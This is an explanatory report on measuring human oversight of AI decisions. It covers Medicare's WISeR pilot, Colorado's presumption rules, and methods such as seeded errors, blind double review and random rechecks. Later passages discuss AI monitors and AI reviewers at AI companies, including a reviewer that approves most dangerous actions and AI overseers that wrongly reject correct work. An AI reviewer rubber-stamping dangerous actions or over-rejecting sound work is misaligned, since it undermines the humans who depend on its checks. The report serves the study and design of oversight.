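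CMS also exempts doctors and clinics from review if they submit at least ten requests and vendors approve at least 90% of them. A clinic that sends ten requests qualifies with one refusal but not with two. A vendor can't earn anything from an exempt clinic, so it has a reason to refuse a second request if it expects to refuse many more later. But if a review costs $40 and a refusal earns $225, a vendor loses money on any clinic whose requests it refuses less than about 18% of the time. It would do better to exempt that clinic, and CMS lets vendors lower the 90% threshold but not raise it.

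### WISeR's first year

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the programme. According to EFF, the records show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months and that Virtix refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, vendors approved 62% of requests at first and 84% after human review, according to a Washington Post analysis cited by AASM, a sleep medicine association.

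Private Medicare plans refuse about 12% of standard requests, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*. The comparison with WISeR is weak because CMS chose the WISeR services for their expected waste. As with risk-based tax audits, reviewers should find more to refuse among these services than in ordinary care.

Critics also point to appeals. In a letter released by Rep. DelBene's office (2026), House Democrats cited inspector general reports in which private Medicare plans' refusals were reversed on appeal 75% of the time, and 95% of the time for care after a hospital stay. KFF found a reversal rate of 67%, but also that people rarely appeal. As with the recovery auditors, these percentages cover only the cases that someone thought worth appealing. The letter's complaint that CMS had not released comprehensive data on WISeR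 is harder to answer.

Some early problems had little to do with the incentive to refuse. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor in Ohio, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Vendors were supposed to answer within three days, but one request waited 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six vendors. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. CMS also questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix. The vendors that replied mostly blamed the rushed start, and the letters don't establish that patients lost care they needed.

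Delays can harm patients even when the vendor eventually approves the treatment. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who had to spend ten hours on the road over two trips for one injection. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that had once been completed in about two weeks.

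The programme did reduce use of the services under review. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study in which Neprash and Barnett compared health records from the six states with those from other states.

| Change in use | WISeR states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
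| Services planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop in the services it covered. The records also included patients without Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger. But the effect faded between the first and second quarters. Patients may have received some of the missing early treatment later, or doctors may have learned how to get requests approved.

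The study couldn't determine whether the missing treatments would have been wasteful. Appeals reveal only some wrongful refusals and, as at Social Security, no wrongful approvals. If CMS had independent clinicians recheck a random sample of all requests, it could estimate how many were wrongly refused and how many were wrongly approved. Organisations can recheck a random sample of AI approvals in the same way.

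Health economists writing for the USC Schaeffer Center believe the WISeR pilot could save Medicare money. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* expected only a modest effect in the first year. Most of the spending on these services is on skin substitutes for wounds. Rising prices have driven much of the growth in that spending, and prior authorisation doesn't lower prices. CMS changed what it pays for skin substitutes nationwide at about the same time, so not all the savings on them can be credited to WISeR.

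Congress may end WISeR before better data arrive. The GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it. In June a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The temporary spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026.

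## How disagreement became evidence of human oversight of AI

Under WISeR, software helps review a request and a clinician makes the final decision to refuse it. That arrangement protects patients only if the clinician would sometimes disagree with the software. An outsider can't see how carefully the clinician read the file, but can count how often the clinician and the software disagree. Judges, regulators and lawmakers have started to draw conclusions from that count.

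### Why the law asks for more than a signature

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when there is good reason to doubt it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested it by giving some students in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out a problem, these students missed it more often than students without the aid. They also often followed the aid's wrong advice even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

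Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses this risk in high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard, override or reverse an output. The article doesn't set how often they should override the system. Its only numerical requirement is that, for some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

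Human involvement already mattered under European data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone, such as the refusal of a loan. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators, a company can't avoid the restriction by merely having an employee sign off on every output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and routinely applying the output without any real influence on the result doesn't count as human involvement.

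In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sold banks scores for how likely a person was to repay, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court considered a finding by the German court that referred the case, which was that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

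The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, applies similar reasoning to individual reviewers. According to its guidance on AI, a reviewer's decisions may count as solely automated if the reviewer routinely agrees with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Because both conditions must hold, a reviewer who always agrees but has good notes is safe. Constant agreement is therefore a reason to look for other evidence, and reviewers don't have to override the system a certain number of times.

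California's new rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027, don't take disagreement into account. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

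None of these rules sets a minimum override rate.

### How often a careful reviewer should agree

Suppose an AI tool and a human reviewer each make the same yes-or-no decisions without seeing the other's answer. The tool is right with probability a and the person with probability h. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

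| Accuracy of both | Agreement | Disagreements per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 320 |
| 90% | 82% | 180 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 95 |
| 99% | 98% | 20 |

The tool doesn't influence the person in any row, but agreement rises from 68% to 98% as both become more accurate. Agreement would probably be even higher in practice, because people and machines tend to get some of the same cases wrong.

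The last row is the hardest case for a regulator to judge, because a reviewer who copies every answer agrees with the tool 100% of the time, only two percentage points more than an independent reviewer. An independent reviewer with 99% accuracy has about a 37% chance of never disagreeing with the tool in 50 decisions. A regulator who treated a record without overrides as proof of rubber-stamping would often accuse a careful reviewer.

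Low agreement is better evidence against copying, but it doesn't show that the reviewer read anything. Someone who reverses 2% of the tool's answers at random has the same 98% agreement rate as a reviewer who judges each case independently and disagrees with 2% of the answers. The agreement rate is more informative when the tool is known to be poor. If a tool is right only 80% of the time and the reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, the reviewer must be accepting most of its mistakes.

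### Colorado's two proposed standards

Colorado has turned agreement between a person and an AI tool into a legal presumption. Its governor signed the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act on 14 May 2026, according to Byte Back (2026), a law blog. The Act replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect, and it covers decisions about jobs, housing, education, loans, insurance, healthcare and essential public services. An organisation that uses an AI tool has duties under the Act only if the tool "materially influences" such a decision, which means its output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome.

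An applicant usually can't tell whether a tool's output influenced a decision, and neither can the state's attorney general without access to the organisation's records. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for deciding. Under both, the state would presume influence if the decision-maker reviewed a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output about the person before or during the decision, and the outcome was consistent with it. The state would also presume influence if the tool had screened the information that the decision-maker saw.

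The standards differed in what counted as a minor factor and in how an organisation could rebut the presumption.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A minor factor is one that | Had only a trivial or incidental impact | Was not a substantial factor |
| Evidence for rebuttal | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before seeing the output | The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information |
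| | The decision-maker never saw the output | The outcome was consistent with that information |
| | The decision was not consistent with the output | The decision-maker had the authority to decide on that basis |
| | A documented, consistently applied rule settled the matter, such as a minimum grade | The decision-maker understood the subject well enough |
| | Other persuasive evidence of independent judgment | |

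Byte Back thought that the main difference was how hard the presumption would be to rebut, and that Standard 2 would be easier.

Under Standard 1, a decision that went against the tool's output counted as evidence of human oversight. Standard 2 was closer to California's test and dealt mostly with the review itself. But Standard 1 did not strictly need to count such decisions, because under either standard the presumption arose only when the outcome was consistent with the tool's output.

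### When it pays to disagree

Suppose a hiring manager has one job and two finalists. An AI tool scores Ana at 84 and Ben at 81.

| What the manager does | Who is rejected | Would Colorado's August draft presume influence? |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews both, reads their work and hires Ana | Ben | Yes, unless the employer has evidence of the review |
| Hires Ana because of the score | Ben | Yes, and the employer has little to rebut it with |
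| Interviews both, reads their work and hires Ben | Ana | No |
| Looks at the scores, tosses a coin and hires Ben | Ana | No |

When disagreement with a hiring tool counts as evidence of human oversight, a manager who interviews both finalists and agrees with the tool still has to prove that he made his own judgment, while a manager who tosses a coin and happens to disagree does not. If the finalists seem about equally good, the employer can avoid having to provide that proof by hiring the one with the lower score. The other finalist then loses the job because the tool scored her higher.

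The employer's decision would still depend on the tool. A manager who picks Ben because the tool preferred Ana lets its output determine the result just as much as one who always picks the top name. The attorney general could argue that the tool influenced the decision, but would have to prove it without the presumption.

The reward for disagreeing is also small when there are many applicants. If ten people apply and the manager hires the second-ranked one, eight of the nine rejections, all but Ana's, still match the ranking.

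The incentive to disagree with the tool is larger when it gives a separate recommendation for each person. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 60 of 100 applicants. The manager rejects 54 of those and six of the other 40, so the manager and the tool agree on 88 applicants, and the state would presume that the tool influenced 54 rejections. If notices and follow-up take the employer half an hour for each of those rejections, the total is 27 hours. The employer saves half an hour each time the manager rejects one of the other 40 applicants instead of one of the 60.

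But a manager who has read the applications has an easier option, which is to write a note on each one. If a note takes five minutes and is good enough to rebut the presumption, notes on all 54 take four and a half hours. Disagreeing for its own sake is therefore most attractive to employers whose managers have nothing to write down, and those are the employers the presumption was supposed to catch.

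### What businesses and civil-society groups wanted

An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 but kept the condition that the output match the outcome. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to this condition. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the tool on independent grounds. Crenshaw argued that the condition therefore "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it" and could remove the incentive to have people review outputs at all.

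The figures for independent reviewers support the first part of this argument, since better reviewers and better tools agree more often. The second part is weaker because, as Crenshaw acknowledged, the draft let organisations rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. An employer who wanted to escape the presumption would therefore still have a strong reason to have someone read the applications. The Chamber wanted the state to stop relying on the match and instead consider whether the decision-maker had authority, understood the subject and reviewed other information.

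CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, had asked in July for a more generous rule. It wanted the state to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act whenever a human keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person refers to the output. An employer could then avoid the Act by writing that authority into a job description. But automation bias affects even people who have full authority to ignore the machine, so having that authority is poor evidence that they exercise it.

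In October the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay warned that many of the proposed rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm. Standard 2 gives some grounds for this worry, because an employer can document a short interview for every candidate and then hire whoever has the highest score. If the interviews went reasonably well, that hire is also consistent with "other information".

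The presumption has a sensible purpose despite its flaws. The employer knows what the manager read and for how long, and the rejected applicant doesn't, so it is reasonable to ask the employer for the evidence. The state could ask for it whenever the manager saw the output, whether or not the manager agreed with it.

### The rules that Colorado adopted

The final version, which the attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026, seems to have moved in that direction. The passages quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, base the presumption on whether the employer reviewed the output "before or during the decision-making process" and do not mention a match.

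In the rules' hiring example, a manager talks to all the applicants and reads samples of their work, but also sees how an AI tool scored them. The state still presumes that the score influenced the decision, because the manager saw it while deciding, but the manager can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. Pepper (2026) had already warned employers in *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* that hiring from the top of a ranked list would trigger the presumption under either of the August standards.

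Evidence for rebuttal now includes:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the output
- the time reasonably necessary to do that review
- the authority to carry it out, and expertise in the subject
- a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Because reviewers must have enough time, a volume target could create a legal problem. If an employer gives a recruiter two hours to review 200 applications, the recruiter has 36 seconds for each. That schedule would make it harder for the employer to show that the recruiter independently weighed work samples and references.

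The last item keeps disagreement as evidence. This matters if the presumption no longer depends on a match, because an employer that hires Ben must then rebut the presumption too, and can point out that the tool preferred Ana. The coin-tossing manager could therefore still cite the disagreement, though it wouldn't show anything about the quality of the review. An employer might also try to use earlier decisions against the tool's recommendation to show that its managers feel free to disagree. That would give it a reason to keep its override rate above zero, although the rules as Staney describes them don't require a specific number.

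The practical effect is still uncertain. Staney wrote on 3 December that the rules were adopted but not yet final. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the earlier law, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. A court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules in that case. Even then, only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption also determines only whether the Act covers a decision, not whether the decision was discriminatory or wrong.

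### Human review after a refusal

When the Act does cover a refusal, the applicant can ask for a second decision by a person, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The August draft's rules on this second decision went further in treating disagreement as a sign of quality. Rule 7.7 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* stated that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful".

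It contained no similar sentence about confirming a decision, but it did accept that a reviewer may confirm one. In one example, a shop's AI tool refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer finds that the tool worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the required level, confirms the refusal, and doesn't have to look further.

The one-sided sentence could still influence a cautious company. Suppose its reviewers handle 200 requests a year and find six wrong refusals, so they reverse 3%. A compliance manager who worries that this looks like rubber-stamping might suggest that 10% would look better. To reach 10%, the reviewers would have to reverse 14 refusals they think were right.

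Those mistakes favour the applicants, unlike the extra refusals under WISeR. With loans, the company bears much of the cost when people can't repay, though the borrowers may suffer too. With a fixed number of flats, any flat given to someone through a mistaken reversal is unavailable to another tenant.

Under the same rule, reviewers must also have real authority to approve, change or override a decision. The draft explained that upper management must not steer them and that the company must protect them from retaliation. This would probably have ruled out a target for reversals, since pushing reviewers to reverse more decisions steers them as much as pushing them to reverse fewer.

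The draft also required much better evidence than a count. For each review, the company would have to record who did it and when, their training, the evidence they had, whether they approved, modified or overrode the output, and why. The reasons had to address the applicant's own evidence, not just describe how the tool generally works. An investigator with those records could read a sample of confirmations and judge whether the reasons made sense. Crenshaw complained that the October version of these requirements was still more prescriptive than the Act, which calls for a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

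### When employees must agree with the algorithm

Some employers may want their staff to override AI tools less often. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota. *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off care too early, and disciplined and fired employees who deviated from them, even when a patient needed to stay longer.

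The news site STAT reported that naviHealth had aimed to keep patients' nursing home stays within 1% of the length the program predicted. UnitedHealth says it uses the program only as a guide and bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria.

No court has established that the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the court could examine whether UnitedHealth had kept that promise. A judge deciding whether a case can proceed assumes the facts in the complaint are correct, so the ruling was not a finding about what UnitedHealth did.

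If an employer set such a target, it would leave very little room for judgment. Suppose an employee manages 50 patients and the program predicts 16 days for each, or 800 days in total. If the 1% applies to the total, the employee can go over by eight days. If one patient develops an infection and needs ten more days, the employee has to send someone else home two days early to meet the target. If the 1% applies to each patient separately, the employee can't add even one day for anyone.

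This is an agreement target with a machine in place of the checker. A content moderator who had to match a human checker could appeal, and the checker might concede, but a good argument from an employee doesn't change a prediction. The target also makes the override rate useless as evidence about the program, because employees might follow nearly all of its predictions either because the predictions are excellent or because they are afraid of losing their jobs.

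Medicare has since told private insurers that they can use algorithms to help with coverage decisions but must base each decision on the patient's own circumstances, so a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care. An employee who may depart from the prediction by only 1% would also struggle to meet the European test, because they would have no practical authority to change the decision.

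### Rejection floors for AI reviewers

The reviewer is increasingly an AI model too. In April 2026, OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot in which an AI reviewer considered 720 actions and denied seven, or about 1%. Someone who suspected rubber-stamping might propose a rejection floor of 5%. That floor would require the reviewer to deny 36 actions, including 29 that it had approved.

Whether that would be an improvement depends on how many of the 713 approved actions were dangerous and whether the reviewer's 29 extra denials would catch them. If all 713 were safe, the floor would block 29 safe actions and prevent no harm. If three were dangerous and the extra denials included all three, the floor would also block 26 safe actions, so it would be worthwhile only if allowing a dangerous action did at least nine times as much harm as blocking a safe one. If 29 were dangerous and the reviewer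 denied exactly those, the floor would be very valuable, but this would mean that the reviewer had approved about four-fifths of all the dangerous actions without the floor.

The seven denials alone don't show whether the review was careful, which is true of any low rejection rate. The reviewers could also have denied the wrong seven actions. To find out, someone would have to check the approved actions or add some to the review whose right answers they already knew.

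AI reviewers can also reject too much work without a minimum rejection rate. In a 2026 experiment covering 4,551 judgments by AI overseers, elaborate records of how the work was done led some overseers to reject correct work. A long record may give an overseer more places to find a fault, even one that doesn't affect the answer.

That matters for rules that rely on paperwork. Colorado doesn't let AI assist in the human review that follows a refusal, but a company or regulator could still use a model to audit the files afterwards. The timestamps, training records and written reasons in those files would help an auditor judge whether a person had considered the case. But an AI auditor that reacted like some of the overseers in the experiment might find fault with the best-documented decisions, and its high rejection rate would make it look thorough.

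## How to test reviewers without fixing how often they reject

A manager can check how well reviewers work by planting cases with known answers, asking reviewers for their verdict before they see the AI's, having two people judge the same case, or rechecking a random sample of finished work. None of these requires reviewers to reject a particular share of items.

### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test item with a known right answer, mixed in with real work. Suppose reviewers in an office check an AI system's decisions on refund requests. A tester takes a request that the AI correctly approved, changes the purchase date so that the customer is too late for a refund, and puts it in the queue still marked "approve". The software records the reviewer's verdict and then withdraws the case, so the office doesn't pay out if the reviewer misses the error.

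The share of seeds that reviewers catch is an estimate of H, the share of all defects they catch. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeds, the best estimate is 80%, but luck plays a part. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range for the true rate:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, n is the number of seeds, and z is 1.96. For 40 out of 50, the range is about 67% to 89%. For four out of five, it is 38% to 96%, which is too wide to be of much use in judging the reviewer.

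A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted mistake, so the office also has to check for wrongful rejections. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a test of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in AI papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to see how many the tool found, and had people check whether the problems it reported were real.

### Projected weapons at airports

Many airports test their security officers with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Under EU rules, officers who catch too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to screening.

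Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the projected threats. They asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, and 34% were unrealistic by these ratings. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Of the images of loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of the images of bags.

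Unrealistic threats are probably easier to spot, so officers are likely to catch fewer than 88% of real threats. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because officers who do better on projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) also retrains officers whose monthly score is too low. But GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) found that in one year, nearly 14% of airports sent no results to the national database. Some new X-ray machines couldn't run the test software, and some older ones couldn't upload results automatically.

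The TSA also sends testers through checkpoints with prohibited items. When an outside contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than when local staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and some airports struggled to find testers the officers wouldn't recognise. The gap narrowed after headquarters discussed the results with local managers. An office that uses seeds should therefore have someone outside the reviewers' department write them.

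### Planted errors in AI outputs

The evidence on people who check AI outputs comes from one-off studies, such as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and the study with AI scores for teaching videos. In both, people missed many of the planted errors.

AI companies also employ people to check what their own AI agents do. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, write that testers have planted failures to check the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a similar test of the people who review what the monitors flag. They propose such a test and, besides airports, cite the example of US clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results the regulator already knows.

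Less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches a human safety reviewer. Planting flaws throughout that activity would test the whole system as well as the reviewers. If the monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws and the reviewers catch 60 of those 80, the reviewers' catch rate is 75% but the system's is 60%.

AI reviewers are easier to test. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak made by deleting information instead of adding a mistake. A tester who plants only wrong numbers would not discover this weakness. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors may also have raised the most groundless objections.

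Planted errors can also be much easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on an AI system that answers questions by querying a database. Rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kind they covered, and checks that relied on an AI judge stopped 70–90%. But together the checks stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the AI actually produced. They also stopped at least a third of the correct answers, so even the figures for planted errors overstate how well the checks tell wrong answers from right ones.

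Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a measure of this gap:

ρ = share of the AI's own errors missed / share of independently planted errors missed

If a reviewer misses half of the AI's own errors but only a fifth of the planted ones, ρ is 2.5, and the seeds make the reviewer look much better than they are. The simplest remedy is to base new seeds on mistakes the AI has made, including omissions.

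### Frequent seeds and expectations

Planted errors also raise the share of items that contain an error. Airports want this because officers tend to miss weapons when they appear very rarely. But reviewers who come to expect more errors may also reject more items that are sound.

Suppose 1,000 real items include 20 with errors. The reviewer has a d′ of 2, treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful, and fully adjusts to the share of errors in the queue.

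| Seeds added | Items with an error | Real errors caught (of 20) | Sound items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3% | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 11% | 10 | 20 |

With 100 seeds, the reviewer catches about six more real errors than with none but wrongly rejects about 18 more sound items. The seeds have about the same effect as telling the reviewer to expect 11% of items to be bad. That trade-off may be acceptable at an airport, where a wrong rejection only means opening a bag, but not in an office that refuses people benefits. The test result is also misleading, because the reviewer catches 48% of errors with the seeds and only 17% without them. Using ten seeds keeps the distortion small, but collecting 50 results then takes five batches.

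### A verdict before the AI's answer

In another kind of test, the reviewer records a verdict on the case before seeing the AI's answer. The software then shows the answer, and the reviewer makes a final decision. The office learns how often the reviewer initially disagrees with the AI and how often they then switch to its answer.

Suppose a reviewer's first verdict differs from the AI's in 12 of 100 cases, and the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in ten of them. Switching was sensible if the AI was right in nine of those ten, but if it was right in only four, the reviewer gave up six correct verdicts. To tell whether switching was sensible, someone has to work out the right answers in the cases where they differed.

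An AI can still influence a reviewer's final decision after the reviewer has recorded a first verdict. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw an AI system's estimate, and then gave a final one. On average they moved about halfway towards the AI, so a pathologist who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would typically end up near 50%. They moved further when they were short of time. This shift isn't necessarily a mistake, since the average of two estimates is often better than either, but it could only be measured because the pathologists had recorded their first estimates.

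The method takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so it suits a random sample better than the whole queue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), which recommends both this method and planted errors, also warns that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A hurried reviewer can type "approve" without reading, or look up the AI's answer in another window. An employer who wants evidence for a regulator such as Colorado's may not mind, provided the reviewer enters something.

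### Blind double review

Two reviewers can also judge the same case without seeing each other's verdicts. The share of cases on which they agree is hard to interpret by itself. If both reject 10% of items at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

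If these reviewers agreed on 91% of items, κ would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

Even experts can disagree widely. In a pilot study for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten annotators reviewed the same 50 suspected errors in an AI system's medical decisions. Their agreement (κ) was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists used a fixed scoring guide to assess 280 AI-assisted research runs and reached an average κ of 0.67. An office whose reviewers have a κ of 0.28 should clarify its rules before blaming anyone for missing an error.

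Double review can also give a rough estimate of how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If the second reviewer finds 60% of all errors, there are 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. Together they found 23, so they missed an estimated two. The true number missed is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one reviewer to spot tends to be hard for the other.

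This method requires a second full review of each case, plus someone to settle disagreements. If the office scores reviewers on how often they agree, they will start to guess each other's verdicts, as Facebook's moderators did with their checkers' verdicts. The office should therefore use the results to find unclear rules and difficult cases, not to rank reviewers.

### Rechecking approvals and rejections

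A random recheck tests reviewers on real work rather than on seeded errors. After the reviewers have decided, the office draws a random sample of approvals and another of rejections, then gives the cases to someone else without the original verdicts. The recheck reveals both missed defects and wrongful rejections. Reviewers can't prepare for it because nobody knows in advance which cases it will cover.

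Suppose the second person rechecks 300 approvals and finds no defects. If a share p of all approvals had a defect, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. The office can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its approvals contain a defect. This assumes the second person catches every defect. If they catch only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%.

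A limit of 1% is not very reassuring when a single error could be a disaster. If one approval in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the office would have to recheck about 30,000 approvals and find no catastrophic errors. Seeds can test whether reviewers recognise severe errors, but only the kinds somebody has thought of, and they can't show how often such errors occur.

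Public agencies already recheck random samples, as Social Security did with its judges' decisions. For AI companies, this is mostly a proposal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that companies track defects in randomly selected AI outputs, such as code changes, and record how severe each defect was and when someone found it. They expect this to take more effort than their other measures of oversight, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in work such as a scientific paper.

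Reviewing ordinary cases as well as those that software flags can catch errors the software missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checks in US food assistance. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when ordinary reviews were added.

### The override rate as an alarm

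The override rate is more informative once an office has measured the AI's error rate with random rechecks. Suppose the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and reviewers override 0.3%. Even if every override is right, they catch only 7.5% of the errors (0.3 / 4). If they override 10% instead, at least six in ten overrides are wrong.

Ghanem also suggests comparing the two rates, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero "is not reviewing". That is too strict for a short run of cases, but if careful reviewers normally override 3.5% of cases, a careful reviewer would practically never review 1,000 cases without overriding any.

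An unusual rejection rate is a reason to look at the cases, since the AI may have improved or one reviewer may have received easier work. Other signs of activity are just as ambiguous. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), human reviewers of open-source AI projects wrote 36% as many comments per line of code in June 2026 as in early 2024 for changes written with AI, and 46% as many for other changes. The reviewers may have paid less attention, but comment rates alone don't show whether they missed more errors.

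One objection is that any number a manager watches will become a target, even without a reward. US patent examiners, for example, became afraid to allow applications when a high allowance rate attracted attention. Reviewers who know that a low override rate leads to questions may override a few more cases to be safe.

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong, and reverses 35 at random to look normal, without reading any of them. The override rate is then 3.5%, which doesn't set off the alarm. But a recheck of the overrides will quickly show that only one or two were justified, and the reviewer will catch only about two of every 50 seeded errors.

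A nervous reviewer who reverses ten borderline cases is much harder to detect, because the person who rechecks them may not be sure either. The objection is largely right about these cases. An office can reduce the pressure by investigating high rates as well as low ones, and by keeping the figures out of appraisals, as US law requires for tax collectors' enforcement results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers may later use such data to judge performance anyway.

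Reviewers can also start aiming for good recheck results, but they can lower both missed defects and wrongful rejections only by deciding more like the person who rechecks their work. That improves their reviews if this person is usually right.

### A design for 10,000 recommendations a month

Suppose ten reviewers each check 1,000 AI recommendations a month. They spend six minutes on each recommendation, which adds up to 1,000 hours a month across the team. The AI is wrong in 4% of cases. The reviewers catch three-quarters of these errors and wrongly override 0.5% of the correct recommendations. In total, they override about 350 recommendations and approve about 9,650, of which about 100 are wrong. Judging a case from scratch takes 12 minutes.

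| Test | Cases a month | Extra hours | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds based on real AI errors | 50 | 30 | Routine at airports; only short studies with AI outputs |
| Verdict before the AI's answer, plus a second blind reviewer | 100 | 35 | Yes, in research |
| Blind recheck of approvals | 300 | 60 | Public agencies do similar checks; proposed for AI companies |
| Blind recheck of overrides | 100 | 20 | As above |
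| Override rate compared with the AI's error rate | All | Almost none | Only proposed |

The combination is untested, and the hours are guesses. They add up to 145, so either the office needs one or two more people, or each reviewer can handle only about 870 recommendations.

Experienced staff who report to a different manager do the rechecks, without seeing the reviewer's name, the verdict or the AI's answer. About 22% of the cases they see will contain an AI error, compared with 4% in the ordinary queue. This higher rate could make them too strict, so a third person settles every disagreement after the original reviewer has had a chance to explain.

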